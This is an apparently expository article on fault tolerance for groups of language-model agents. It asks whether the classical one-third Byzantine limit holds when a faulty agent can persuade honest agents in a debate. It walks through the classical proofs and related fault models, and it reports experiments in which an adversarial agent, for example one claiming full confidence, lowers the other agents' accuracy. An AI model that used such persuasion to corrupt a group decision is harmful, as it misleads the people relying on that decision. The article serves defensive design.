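# Byzantine fault tolerance among language-model agents that can be persuaded

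## Byzantine fault tolerance and the one-third limit

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision even when some of them behave arbitrarily. Faulty computers may crash, send garbage, or deliberately coordinate their lies. The theory dates to the late 1970s. Its best-known result is that, without extra assumptions, a group of n computers can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, which means that fewer than one third can be faulty. Flight-control computers, replicated databases and several blockchains depend on protocols built to that limit.

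Researchers now apply this theory to groups of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program that puts the task and any incoming messages into a language model's prompt and treats the text the model returns as the agent's answer, vote or next action. Multi-agent debate is a common way for several agents to decide together. Each agent first answers the question alone. A coordinating program then copies each agent's answer, usually with the reasoning behind it, into the other agents' next prompts, and each agent revises or repeats its answer. After a set number of rounds, the coordinating program returns the most frequent final answer.

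Suppose four agents work on a sum. Three correctly answer 42, and the fourth answers 48 with a long, confident derivation. In the next round, one of the three may find the derivation convincing and switch to 48, as the protocol allows. It is then a persuaded agent, meaning one that follows its protocol but endorses a false answer because of what another agent said. Whether the one-third limit protects a group with persuaded agents depends on where the limit comes from and what its proofs assume about non-faulty members.

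### The generals

The problem arose in the 1970s, when a team at SRI International, a research institute in California, was developing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control, partly with money from NASA. Its processors had to synchronize their clocks, agree on one reading from a sensor that gave each of them a slightly different value, and agree on the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit that the team at first thought simple majority voting was enough. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people generally believed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

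Simple voting does not account for equivocation, in which a participant sends contradictory messages to different recipients. A processor with a broken clock might report 12:00 to one neighbour and 12:10 to another. If both neighbours average the reports they receive, they will get different results even though neither has made a mistake.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story, and according to Lamport, the main reason for the paper was to give the problem its new name. Generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and communicate only by messenger. They need a common plan, but some of them are traitors. The paper reduces this to one commander who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If each general has his own opinion, they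 can run the procedure n times, with each general in turn acting as commander and sending his opinion. All the loyal generals then hold the same list of n opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

The group has n agents, and f is the largest number of faulty agents that its designers want it to tolerate. A faulty, or Byzantine, agent may behave in any way. An honest agent follows its protocol, but its answers may still be wrong. *Agreement* means that no two honest agents decide differently. *Validity* restricts which values the group may decide on. The simplest version requires that if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value; stricter versions exist. Without a validity condition, the generals could satisfy agreement by always retreating. *Liveness* means that the group eventually reaches a decision rather than deliberating forever.

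### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The messages are "oral", meaning that the sender controls their whole content, so a traitor can say anything, including lies about what someone else told him. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat".

Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is misreporting the order, validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. The other possibility is that the commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule that satisfies validity must make him attack in both. But in the second case Lieutenant 2 is also loyal. He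 heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which violates agreement.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of this argument. They write that its conclusion is right, but that equally plausible reasoning has led people to false results in this field. Pease and colleagues had already proved that the impossibility holds even with an unlimited number of rounds, so more questioning would not guarantee that the lieutenants could identify the liar.

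Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, later found a proof short enough to follow in full. Suppose that somebody offers a protocol with which three members A, B and C, each starting from a 0 or a 1, reach agreement and validity despite one fault. Build two copies of each member and wire the six into a ring, in the order A0, B0, C0, A1, B1, C1 and back to A0. The copies labelled 0 start with the value 0, those labelled 1 with the value 1. Every machine in the ring has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so it can run its program exactly as it would in a group of three. The ring as a whole solves no problem. Each machine simply runs and outputs something, and the protocol's own guarantees then constrain the outputs:

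- B0 and C0 are neighbours and both start with 0. Their experience is exactly that of two honest members whose third colleague, a faulty A, behaves like A0 toward B and like A1 toward C. Validity makes both decide 0. So C0 outputs 0.
- A1 and B1 are neighbours and both start with 1. They cannot distinguish their position from that of two honest members facing a faulty C, which behaves like C0 toward A and like C1 toward B. So A1 outputs 1.
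- C0 and A1 are neighbours as well. To them the ring looks like a group of three with a faulty B, which behaves like B0 toward C and like B1 toward A. Agreement makes their outputs equal.

C0 outputs 0, A1 outputs 1, and the two outputs are equal, which is a contradiction, so no such protocol can exist. The faulty member in this proof only needs to be able to imitate the remaining four machines of the ring, including copies of the honest members.

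The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a protocol let a group of 3f or fewer members tolerate f traitors. Three generals could then run that protocol by each simulating about a third of the members, at most f each. One traitor among the three would corrupt at most f simulated members, so the protocol would still work and the three generals would reach agreement despite the traitor. Since that is impossible, the number of members n must be at least 3f + 1.

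Approximate agreement is also subject to the one-third limit, which matters for the experiments in which language-model agents try to converge on a number. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who orders a time of attack. The loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this, they could also solve the exact problem. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who arrives at 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who arrives at 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if he is undecided too. Because their two times are within ten minutes of each other, one lieutenant cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat.

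### Four generals suffice

With a fourth general, the problem can be solved in two rounds. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then tells the other two what he received. Every lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed. He follows the majority, or retreats if no two agree.

If the commander is loyal and sends v, each loyal lieutenant receives v from the commander, v from the other loyal lieutenant and an arbitrary value from the traitor. The majority is v, as validity requires. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders x, y and z, but then all three lieutenants are loyal and relay their orders accurately. Each lieutenant therefore has the same three orders, and the majority rule gives them all the same result.

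To handle more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply the procedure recursively. Each lieutenant passes on what he received by acting as commander in a smaller instance of the same problem, designed for one fewer traitor. This takes f + 1 rounds and many messages. With ten generals, three of them traitors, the last of the four rounds alone requires 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Later algorithms, beginning with those in Dolev and Strong's *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, need far fewer messages because the number no longer grows exponentially, but none of them tolerates more traitors than the limit on f allows.

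### The same limit from overlapping quorums

Practical protocols usually collect votes instead of relaying reports of reports. They accept a value once it has a *quorum*, a fixed number q of matching votes. The one-third limit can also be derived by counting votes, and this derivation is easier to apply to voting agents.

Suppose a group has n = 4 members, at most f = 1 of them is faulty, and an order needs a quorum of q = 3 votes. If members 1, 2 and 3 voted for "attack" and members 2, 3 and 4 voted for "retreat", then members 2 and 3 voted for both. At least one of them is honest, and the protocol forbids honest members from voting for both orders. The two quorums therefore cannot both exist, whatever the faulty member does. The group can also proceed without the faulty member, because the three honest members are enough for a quorum.

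Three members cannot meet both aims if one of them may be faulty. If q = 2, members 1 and 2 can back "attack" while members 2 and 3 back "retreat", because member 2 may be faulty and send a different vote to each side. If q = 3, no such split can happen, but the faulty member can block every decision by keeping silent.

In general, two quorums of size q drawn from n members share at least 2q − n of them. To make sure that the overlap contains an honest member, it must be larger than f:

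2q − n ≥ f + 1

To make sure that the faulty members cannot block a decision by silence, the honest ones must be able to fill a quorum on their own:

q ≤ n − f

Putting the largest permitted q into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which is n ≥ 3f + 1. In the smallest permitted group, n = 3f + 1, the quorum is q = 2f + 1 and two quorums share at least f + 1 members. Seven agents can withstand two faulty ones with quorums of five, and ten can withstand three with quorums of seven. The formula q = 2f + 1 applies only to that smallest group. For five agents with f = 1 it would give a quorum of three, but they need four, because two quorums of three out of five may share only one member. The overlap argument dates from the start of the field, since the 1980 proof by Pease and colleagues relies on the fact that two sets of more than (n + f)/2 members share more than f.

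If failed members only stop and never lie, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f failures. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains that f + 1 members must take part in each step so that at least one of them does not fail afterwards. Any two groups of f + 1 out of 2f + 1 share at least one member, which is enough when nobody lies. When f members may lie, the groups must share at least f + 1 members so that at least one of them is honest. The extra members make this larger overlap possible.

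The generals' argument for the one-third limit applies to any protocol with unsigned messages. The quorum argument holds even when votes are signed and the network is slow, but only for protocols that decide as soon as they have enough votes. The limit can change under other conditions.

### Signatures, and channels that only identify the sender

The traitor in the three-general story succeeds because he can misquote the commander. Signatures prevent this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a message he has signed, and anyone can verify the signature. Suppose a treacherous commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other. When the lieutenants show each other their orders, both learn that the commander is the traitor, and they reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders. With signatures, three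 generals can therefore cope with one traitor. The ring proof also fails, because the faulty member would have to forge its honest colleagues' signatures to imitate the rest of the ring.

With more traitors, the lieutenants add their own signatures to an order and pass it on, for f + 1 rounds. That many rounds are enough because an order with f + 1 signatures must carry at least one from an honest member, who has already sent the order to everybody. Traitors therefore cannot hold an order back until the last round and then reveal it to only some of the honest members. Dolev and Strong (1983) reduced the number of messages to one proportional to n times f. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, even with signatures. The version of their theorem in Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog on distributed computing, allows any number of faulty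 members below n.

That last statement needs qualifying, because the limit with signed messages depends on the problem. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, also credit signatures with protecting against any number of corrupted parties. This applies to broadcast, where one commander has a value and the rest must receive it consistently. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper instead gives 2f + 1 as the group size that suffices with signatures, and *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* treats f faults among 2f + 1 parties as the best possible. This figure applies when every member starts with its own value and the group must agree on the honest members' value if they all start with the same one.

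A group of four that must tolerate two faulty members shows why the second task is harder. Suppose all four are honest and follow the protocol, but members 1 and 2 start with 0 while members 3 and 4 start with 1. Members 1 and 2 cannot rule out that they are the only honest members and that the other two are faulty and only pretending to be honest, so validity requires them to decide 0. Members 3 and 4 must decide 1 for the same reason. Agreement fails even though every signature is genuine, because members cannot tell who is honest when half the group may be faulty.

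An *authenticated channel* tells the receiver who the immediate sender of a message is. A signature stays attached when someone forwards the message, so a third party can check what the original author wrote. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the phrase "authenticated Byzantine agreement" refers to signatures. Lamport and colleagues assume authenticated channels for their oral messages, and the one-third limit still holds. In the story, Lieutenant 1 always knows that he is talking to Lieutenant 2, but he cannot check what the commander told Lieutenant 2.

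Language-model agents often work through a coordinating program that posts each answer, under its author's name, to a transcript that all agents read. If the program is trustworthy, a faulty agent cannot equivocate by sending different answers to different colleagues. A fixed rule applied to the shared transcript then produces agreement with any number of faulty agents. A majority rule also produces validity, as long as more than half of the agents are honest and the honest ones keep their values. The one-third limit is therefore not the binding constraint in such a group. However, if somebody compromises the program or it drops messages, agents may again see different sets of answers.

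### Timing, and replicated services

Everything said about signatures assumes a *synchronous* network, in which messages arrive within a known time. If delivery takes at most μ and honest clocks differ by at most τ, a message due to be sent at time T must arrive by T + μ + τ, and a receiver that has nothing by then can conclude that the sender is faulty. Members can also delay a decision until any contradictory signed votes have had time to reach them, which is how signed protocols can work with fewer members than the quorum argument requires. Most debate systems are roughly synchronous, since the coordinating program waits until every agent has answered or timed out.

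In an *asynchronous* network, where delays have no known bound, a silent member may be crashed, malicious or just slow. The limit then returns to 3f + 1, even with signatures. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. A member can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f members may never reply. But the f silent members may be honest and slow, in which case all f faulty members are among those that replied. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n > 3f. Signatures don't help because they establish who wrote a message, and the problem here is messages that haven't arrived.

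Even 3f + 1 members cannot guarantee a decision without some assumption about timing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee one in a fully asynchronous network if a single member may crash. Castro and Liskov's protocol ensures that two honest members never settle on different results, however slow the network is, but it guarantees liveness only if delays do not keep growing indefinitely.

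Their protocol decides the order of commands. The technique, *state machine replication*, treats a service such as a bank's ledger as a machine whose state changes as it executes commands. Several computers each hold a copy of the machine, called a replica. If all replicas start in the same state, and a given command in a given state always has the same effect, then replicas that execute the same commands in the same order stay identical, so they only need to agree on the order.

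One replica, the primary, gives each incoming request a number and sends it to the others. The replicas then tell one another which request they received under that number. A replica that has the primary's message and 2f matching ones from others announces that it is ready to commit. It executes the request once it has 2f + 1 matching announcements and has executed all earlier requests. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas report it, since at least one of them must be honest. If the primary appears to have failed, the replicas replace it. Castro and Liskov ran a networked file system this way that was 3 percent slower than the ordinary unreplicated version, a result that did much to turn Byzantine fault tolerance from theory into practical engineering.

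Giving each replica a small trusted component can lower the number again. *Minimal Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Veronese, Correia and colleagues, 2009) presents protocols that need only 2f + 1 replicas in an asynchronous network. The component numbers outgoing messages and never gives two messages the same number, so a replica cannot send conflicting messages to different replicas without being detected.

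| Faults | Network and equipment | Smallest group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only stop | Asynchronous | 2f + 1 | Liskov |
| Arbitrary | Synchronous, no signatures | 3f + 1 | Pease and colleagues |
| Arbitrary | Synchronous, signatures, one sender | Any n above f | Dolev and Strong |
| Arbitrary | Synchronous, signatures, every member has a value | 2f + 1 | *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* |
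| Arbitrary | Asynchronous, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 | Castro and Liskov |
| Arbitrary | Asynchronous, trusted component in each replica | 2f + 1 | Veronese and colleagues |

### What the proofs take for granted

All the arbitrary-fault entries in that table rest on the same premises about the members of the group.

The designers choose in advance the maximum number of faulty members, f, that the system must tolerate, and the guarantee no longer holds once f + 1 members are faulty. To justify this limit, Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. When the system may be attacked, this requires members to have different implementations of the software, different operating systems, and different passwords and administrators. Agents that run the same language model from nearly the same prompt fall far short of this independence, because an input that misleads one of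 them will probably mislead several.

**Honest members run a correct update rule.** An update rule turns the messages a member has received into its next value or its decision. The four generals take the majority of three reports, and Castro and Liskov's replicas count matching messages. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly, and Castro and Liskov treat a replica as non-faulty if it follows theirs. The premise requires both that members obey the rule and that the rule has been proved to produce agreement. Replication also requires determinism, meaning that equal inputs give equal outputs, and a language model whose replies are sampled at random does not ordinarily provide it.

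Faulty members may collude without limit, sharing everything they know and acting on a joint plan. Castro and Liskov's adversary can also delay honest members and their messages, though not forever, and its only other restriction is that it lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Lamport and colleagues even let traitors forge one another's signatures. The guarantee is strong because it holds against such capable attackers. When n falls below 3f + 1, some adversary can defeat the group, but a less skilled one may fail, so an experiment in which agents agree despite having too many faulty members does not contradict the theorem.

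The proofs also assume that messages between honest members arrive and that the receiver knows who sent them. This is usually a minor concern when one program coordinates the agents.

The premise about the update rule is the easiest of these to overlook when someone quotes the limit on its own. That n ≥ 3f + 1 suffices is an existence theorem, meaning that some algorithm lets a group of that size reach agreement. Pease and colleagues describe their algorithms as meant to "demonstrate existence". The theorem implies nothing about a group of the same size that follows a different procedure. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, make this point about language-model agents. In their number game, every agent proposes an integer each round, sees the others' proposals from the previous round, and tries to converge with them. Agents guided only by their prompts sometimes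 failed to agree in groups well within the limit, and did better when a trimming filter first removed the extreme proposals. Anand and Pappas see no conflict with the theorem. The failures reflect the difference between what prompted agents happen to do and what a proven rule would have done.

Their agents exchanged bare integers. Agents in a debate exchange arguments, and each agent's new answer is whatever the model writes after reading them. Four debating agents with one faulty member satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1, as the four generals do. But the generals' guarantee depends on a second round in which each loyal lieutenant faithfully repeats what he received and then takes the majority value, regardless of any argument. Debating agents don't get the same guarantee from meeting the bound, because their second round is meant to let them change their minds.

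## What kind of fault a persuaded agent is

In the four-agent sum, agent 4 is faulty and argues for 48, while agents 1, 2 and 3 begin with the correct 42. One faulty agent among four is within the limit. If agent 4's derivation convinces one colleague, the final vote is tied at two votes each. If it convinces two, the coordinating program returns 48 by three votes to one. Only agent 4 has broken a rule, and validity required 42 to win because all three honest agents started with it.

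The general argument that persuasion defeats the guarantee runs as follows:

1. The one-third theorem caps the number of members that depart from a correct update rule.
2. In an open discussion, the update rule is the language model's own reading of the messages.
3. A faulty agent's message can make that reading produce a false answer.
4. Therefore f does not cap the number of agents that end up wrong.

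### Testing the premises

The theorem caps f, which counts only the members that disobey a correct rule. But a member can also fail the group by obeying a rule that nobody has proved to work, as the prompted agents in Anand and Pappas's number game sometimes did.

The guarantee also doesn't require the agreed value to be true. If the three honest agents had started with 42, 42 and 48, the basic validity condition would have allowed them to decide on either value. Persuasion violates that condition only when it makes honest agents abandon a value they all started with. Even then, the agreement condition can still hold, because if agent 4 persuades all three, they all decide on 48.

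Debate is designed so that each agent's model decides how to update the agent's answer after reading the other agents' answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives this update rule as a formula for its own protocol. An agent's next answer is whatever its language model returns when given the question, the agent's current answer, and the neighbours' answers that passed a filter, with a score for each. The prompt instructs the model to prefer high-scored answers but allows it to keep its own. The output need not be the majority answer, or even one of the answers received. However, the models do not decide the update in groups whose agents only submit votes for a program to count.

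Experiments by Lee and colleagues show that a faulty message can produce a false answer. Each group had seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary. Under an earlier method that relies on each sender's stated confidence, with the adversary always claiming full confidence, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85 to 17 percent when every agent could talk to every other. On mathematics problems it fell from 81 to 50 percent. The adversary's message does not explain the whole drop, because the weaker agents contributed errors of their own and the method relied on a confidence score that any agent can inflate. With the protocol that Lee and colleagues propose, the strong agents' accuracy in the same arrangement fell only from 83 to 82 percent on the commonsense questions and from 81 to 78 percent on mathematics. Still, a single message that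 works is a counterexample to a guarantee against arbitrary faults, because such a guarantee has to cover the worst message a faulty agent might send.

It follows that f alone does not bound how many agents will be wrong. In the worst case, one faulty agent whose message everybody reads could leave all n members endorsing a false answer. This does not imply that most agents will be wrong, and it may still be possible to bound how many will be, but the bound has to come from something other than f.

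### Is the theorem merely inapplicable?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that the classical theory of Byzantine fault tolerance does not apply to language-model agents because its premises fail, though this does not refute the theory. According to the survey, the theory assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty members, whereas language models sample their outputs and a compromise can spread from agent to agent.

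The logical point is right, and the argument about persuasion does not contradict the theorem, but the reasons given are weaker than the conclusion. The theory already allows Byzantine members to do anything, so it still holds if their reasoning is opaque. Honest replicas need determinism to stay identical, but honest members can agree on a value without it. Each can sample an answer at random, submit it as its starting value and leave the rest to ordinary code. The set of compromised members may change, but researchers have studied faults that move between machines since the early 1990s.

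The impossibility half of the theorem still applies, because it covers every possible update rule, including a language model's reading of messages. A debate over unsigned private messages therefore has no guarantee of success when a third or more of the members are faulty. The guarantee of success below one third holds only if the agents run a proven rule, and this is the guarantee a designer wants when citing n ≥ 3f + 1 for a group of debating agents.

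### Why not count persuaded agents as faulty?

Another reply keeps the theorem but counts every agent that ends up endorsing a falsehood in f, so the old limit applies again. Lee and colleagues do this by defining a "faulty Byzantine" agent as one that follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of internal errors, limited capability or uncertainty. He and Yu (2026) prove in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that such a count is safe for a large enough group, and call it "deliberately pessimistic".

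Designers must fix f before the system runs, but the number of persuaded agents depends on what the faulty ones say. Adding members may not help. If an argument reaches everyone and convinces a third of the honest agents, the persuaded and faulty agents together make up more than a third of the group, whatever its size.

Counting persuaded agents as faulty also narrows the theorem's guarantee, because agreement and validity protect only honest agents. The theorem then guarantees nothing for a persuaded agent or the person relying on it. It guarantees only that the agents nobody persuaded will keep the answer they had in common. This can still be a useful conservative design rule if somebody has measured how many agents a hostile message can convert.

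### Leaving the protocol to ordinary code

The most practical reply is to have conventional software apply the update rule instead of the language model. Agents submit answers, and the software counts them or runs a protocol such as Castro and Liskov's, so arguments can't change how the answers are processed. If the program in the example collects all four answers before any agent reads another's, it finds three votes for 42 and one for 48, and returns 42 regardless of the derivation attached to 48.

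This works, and it makes the premise about the update rule false, but it removes the discussion, which was the reason for using several agents. If the agents debate first and then vote, the software counts the values they hold after the debate. The honest agents may now hold 42, 48 and 48, and the guarantee applies to those values because the protocol takes them as its starting values.

Agents can still be persuaded when they vote separately. In the system that He and Yu model, a proposer submits a change to some infrastructure, and a program sends each validating agent an isolated copy of the proposal and its supporting evidence. No validator sees another's verdict. But they all receive the same evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, they can all make the same mistake, and a correct count of their signatures then certifies it. Code secures how votes become a decision, but each vote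 still depends on the model's judgment of the messages it receives.

### Crashed, Byzantine and self-interested members

Fault-tolerance theory has many classes of fault besides the Byzantine one, and a persuaded agent might fit one of them. The simplest is a crash, and 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f crashes. But a crashed member goes silent, while a persuaded agent still answers on time and in the right format. A persuaded agent also does more damage to a vote. If an agent supporting the answer 42 crashes, 42's lead over 48 shrinks by one vote, but if that agent switches to 48, the lead shrinks by two.

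Byzantine faults include every possible behaviour, including a persuaded agent's. Lee and colleagues point out that the other members cannot distinguish an honest mistake from manipulation. But the Byzantine category also allows for worse behaviour than a persuaded agent's. Unlike the faulty members in the impossibility proofs, a persuaded agent sends the same value, 48, to everybody. It also does not collude with others, and it may change its mind again when it reads a better argument.

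Self-interest is another reason for departing from a protocol. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides members into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic members follow the protocol exactly, even when they would gain by deviating. Rational members deviate if and only if they gain by it. The paper studies services such as a backup system in which students store one another's files, where anybody might be tempted to save disk space. At most (n − 2)/3 of the n members may be Byzantine, so tolerating f Byzantine members takes a group of at least 3f + 2, but all the others may be rational. Rational members that collude count as Byzantine.

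By these definitions a persuaded agent is altruistic, since it does exactly what the protocol tells it to do. The remedies in the BAR model do not help, because they make honest conduct the most profitable choice, for example by imposing extra work on members that answer late, and a persuaded agent is already trying to answer correctly. The reasoning behind the model still applies. Aiyer and colleagues did not cap the number of deviating members, because in their setting every member might deviate, and instead designed a protocol that keeps its guarantees however many do. Debating agents are in a similar position, because each of them might be open to persuasion.

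### Members that attack one property only

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) introduced the *alive-but-corrupt* member, which will do anything to make two clients accept different results, but helps keep the service running if it cannot. The motive is financial. On a blockchain, a thief can gain by spending the same coin twice, but stopping the service would forfeit the fees that members earn from it.

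Their analysis counts such members as faulty when proving that results never conflict, and as honest when proving that the service makes progress. In the version for networks with uncertain delays, a fraction q_r of the replicas must vote for a value before the group certifies it, and a client waits for a larger fraction q_c before treating it as final. The two sets of voters share at least q_c + q_r − 1 of the replicas, and the total fraction of faulty members must be smaller than that. Byzantine members, which may fall silent, can make up at most 1 − q_c. With 100 replicas and thresholds of 70 and 80 votes, the overlap is at least 50, so the service can tolerate 49 faulty members as long as no more than 20 of them are Byzantine. *Orcaella* (2026) still uses this class of fault, and lets clients choose a slower path that tolerates more such members but adds two message delays.

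Like an alive-but-corrupt member, a persuaded agent keeps voting and endangers the result more than progress. But the formula doesn't transfer to persuaded agents, because it protects against clients accepting *different* results and counts members that will sign two contradictory votes to cause this. A persuaded agent signs a single vote for the wrong answer. The practice of counting faults separately for each property does transfer, so a member can count as faulty for one property and not for another.

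Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, separate the properties further. Their *deceitful* members send conflicting messages that could split the group. Their *benign* members never do. They may crash, send outdated messages or broadcast invalid ones that receivers discard, so the most they can do is prevent a decision. With f Byzantine, d deceitful and b benign members, agreement is possible in a network with uncertain delays exactly when

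n > 3f + d + 2b

Ten members can therefore withstand three Byzantine ones, or three deceitful and three benign ones together. Deceitful members are easier to tolerate because members sign their messages and compare what they have received. Two conflicting messages signed by the same member prove fraud, so the group expels that member and continues.

A persuaded agent leaves no such proof. It said 42 in one round and 48 in the next, but it told everybody the same thing each time, and the protocol allows agents to revise their answers. It is therefore not faulty by the definitions in *Basilic*. It doesn't fit the benign class either, although members of that class also never send conflicting messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that a correct member can check locally whether a value is valid, so an invalid message is harmless because receivers discard it. That assumption doesn't hold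 under persuasion, because a persuaded agent's local check has already failed.

### Faults that move from machine to machine

Persuasion can spread and wear off, like an infection. In *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), Ostrovsky and Yung studied networks in which infections keep moving between machines. Such an infection may eventually reach every machine, so a cap on the number ever corrupted would be useless. The theory of mobile faults instead caps the number corrupted at the same time, and f is that cap in the limits below.

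In the usual version, an intruder occupies a machine for a round or more, controls what it sends and stores, and then moves on. The intruder cannot alter the machine's program, which is in protected memory. Researchers call a machine that the intruder has just left *cured*, meaning that it runs the correct program again, but on whatever data the intruder left behind. A cured machine is the closest classical analogue of a persuaded agent, whose model and instructions are intact but whose prompt now contains a false argument that it has accepted.

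The number of members the group needs depends on what a cured machine knows and sends. In *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement*, Bonnet, Défago and colleagues (2014) compare their model with those of Garay, of Sasaki and colleagues, and of Buhrman and colleagues. In *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, Pan and Potop-Butucaru later gave the machines in two of these models a trusted counter, like the one in Veronese and colleagues' replicas, which lowered the minimum group size in both by f.

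| Model | Behaviour of a cured machine | Smallest group | With a trusted counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | Knows it was corrupted; faults move only along with messages | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Garay | Knows it was corrupted and can stay silent for a round | 4f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Does not know; sends everyone the same message, based on corrupted data | 5f + 1 | |
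| Sasaki and colleagues | Does not know; sends out messages that the intruder prepared | 6f + 1 | |

Garay's 1994 algorithm needed more than 6f members, and Banu and colleagues later reduced this to 4f + 1. In 2014, Bonnet and colleagues still listed whether fewer would be enough as an open question. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) proved that even approximate agreement, a weaker task, is impossible in Garay's model with 4f or fewer members.

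The proof that five machines cannot withstand one moving fault in the model of Bonnet and colleagues shows where the extra members go. Call the machines A to E and consider three runs:

- C, D and E start with 0, and the fault jumps back and forth between A and B. In every round it occupies one of the two, while the other works from the data it left there, so both send what machines that started with 1 would send. Validity makes C and D decide 0.
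- A, B and E start with 1, and the fault jumps between C and D, making both act as if they had started with 0. Validity makes A and B decide 1.
- A and B start with 1, C and D start with 0, and the fault stays on E. It makes E support 1 in its messages to A and B, and 0 in its messages to C and D.

In the last run, C and D receive the same messages as in the run where they had to decide 0, while A and B receive the same messages as in the run where they had to decide 1. Honest machines therefore decide differently, and the protocol fails.

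A single moving fault corrupts two machines per round, the one it controls and the one it has just left in a bad state. Sasaki and colleagues count both as Byzantine, which turns the classical 3f bound into 6f. In Bonnet and colleagues' model, the machine the fault has left sends the same message to everybody, and the limit falls to 5f + 1. In this case, a member that sincerely acts on bad information still harms the group, but provably less than a liar does, which is a reason not to treat the two alike.

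The numbers do not apply to debates. An intruder in these models gives up one machine when it takes the next, even in Buhrman's model, where faults travel with messages as a virus would. When an argument convinces another agent, its author and everyone already convinced still hold it, so the number of persuaded agents can grow, while the models keep f constant. Agreement with mobile faults also takes a number of rounds that grows with n in the worst case, and at least one machine must stay uncorrupted for about that long. Debates usually stop after a few rounds.

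Ostrovsky and Yung state two further conditions for resisting mobile viruses. The extra messages that machines exchange to defend themselves must have a special form that cannot carry a virus, and every machine must be able to erase parts of its memory. Ordinary debate meets neither condition. Agents correct each other in free text, which can be as misleading as any other message, and a false argument usually stays in the transcript that they reread each round. A coordinating program could come closer to meeting both conditions by passing on only answers, without the arguments for them, and clearing old messages from the prompts.

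### Epistemic faults

He and Yu define an *epistemic fault* as an incorrect judgment by a member that follows the protocol and does not equivocate. The member may approve an invalid proposal, reject a valid one, abstain when the group needs its vote, or put the proposal in a different category than the other members do. In their example, a request would give a deployment account write access to a live system that it could previously only read. Several validating agents inspect the same request and evidence, and each signs one properly formed approval before the deadline. The approved change breaches a boundary that was supposed to isolate the system's controls.

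He and Yu distinguish *coherent* faults, where several members endorse the same falsehood, from *dispersive* ones, where errors scatter and no wrong answer gets enough votes. Coherent faults can make the group certify something false, while dispersive ones can stall it, and He and Yu derive a separate threshold for each danger. Neither kind can make the group reach two conflicting decisions, because these members never vote twice. In their comparison with *Basilic*, He and Yu mistakenly describe its deceitful members as unable to equivocate, although those members are defined by sending conflicting messages.

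A persuaded agent that endorses a false answer commits an epistemic fault, the closest match among the established classes. The match is incomplete because the definition does not specify a cause. He and Yu list causes that agents share (the same underlying model, training data, prompts, tools or evidence) but do not include arguments from other agents.

The omission affects the mathematics. Their model treats faulty members as a worst-case adversary but the errors of honest members as random, with a distribution that one can estimate beforehand by testing on labelled cases. Persuasion lets the adversary influence how often honest members err. He and Yu do cover the related danger of an attacker who can choose the task or the evidence, in which case they require the bound on honest errors to hold for every possible choice, not just on average. A debate would need the same bound to hold for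 every message a faulty agent might write, which is far harder to test.

### Four borderline cases

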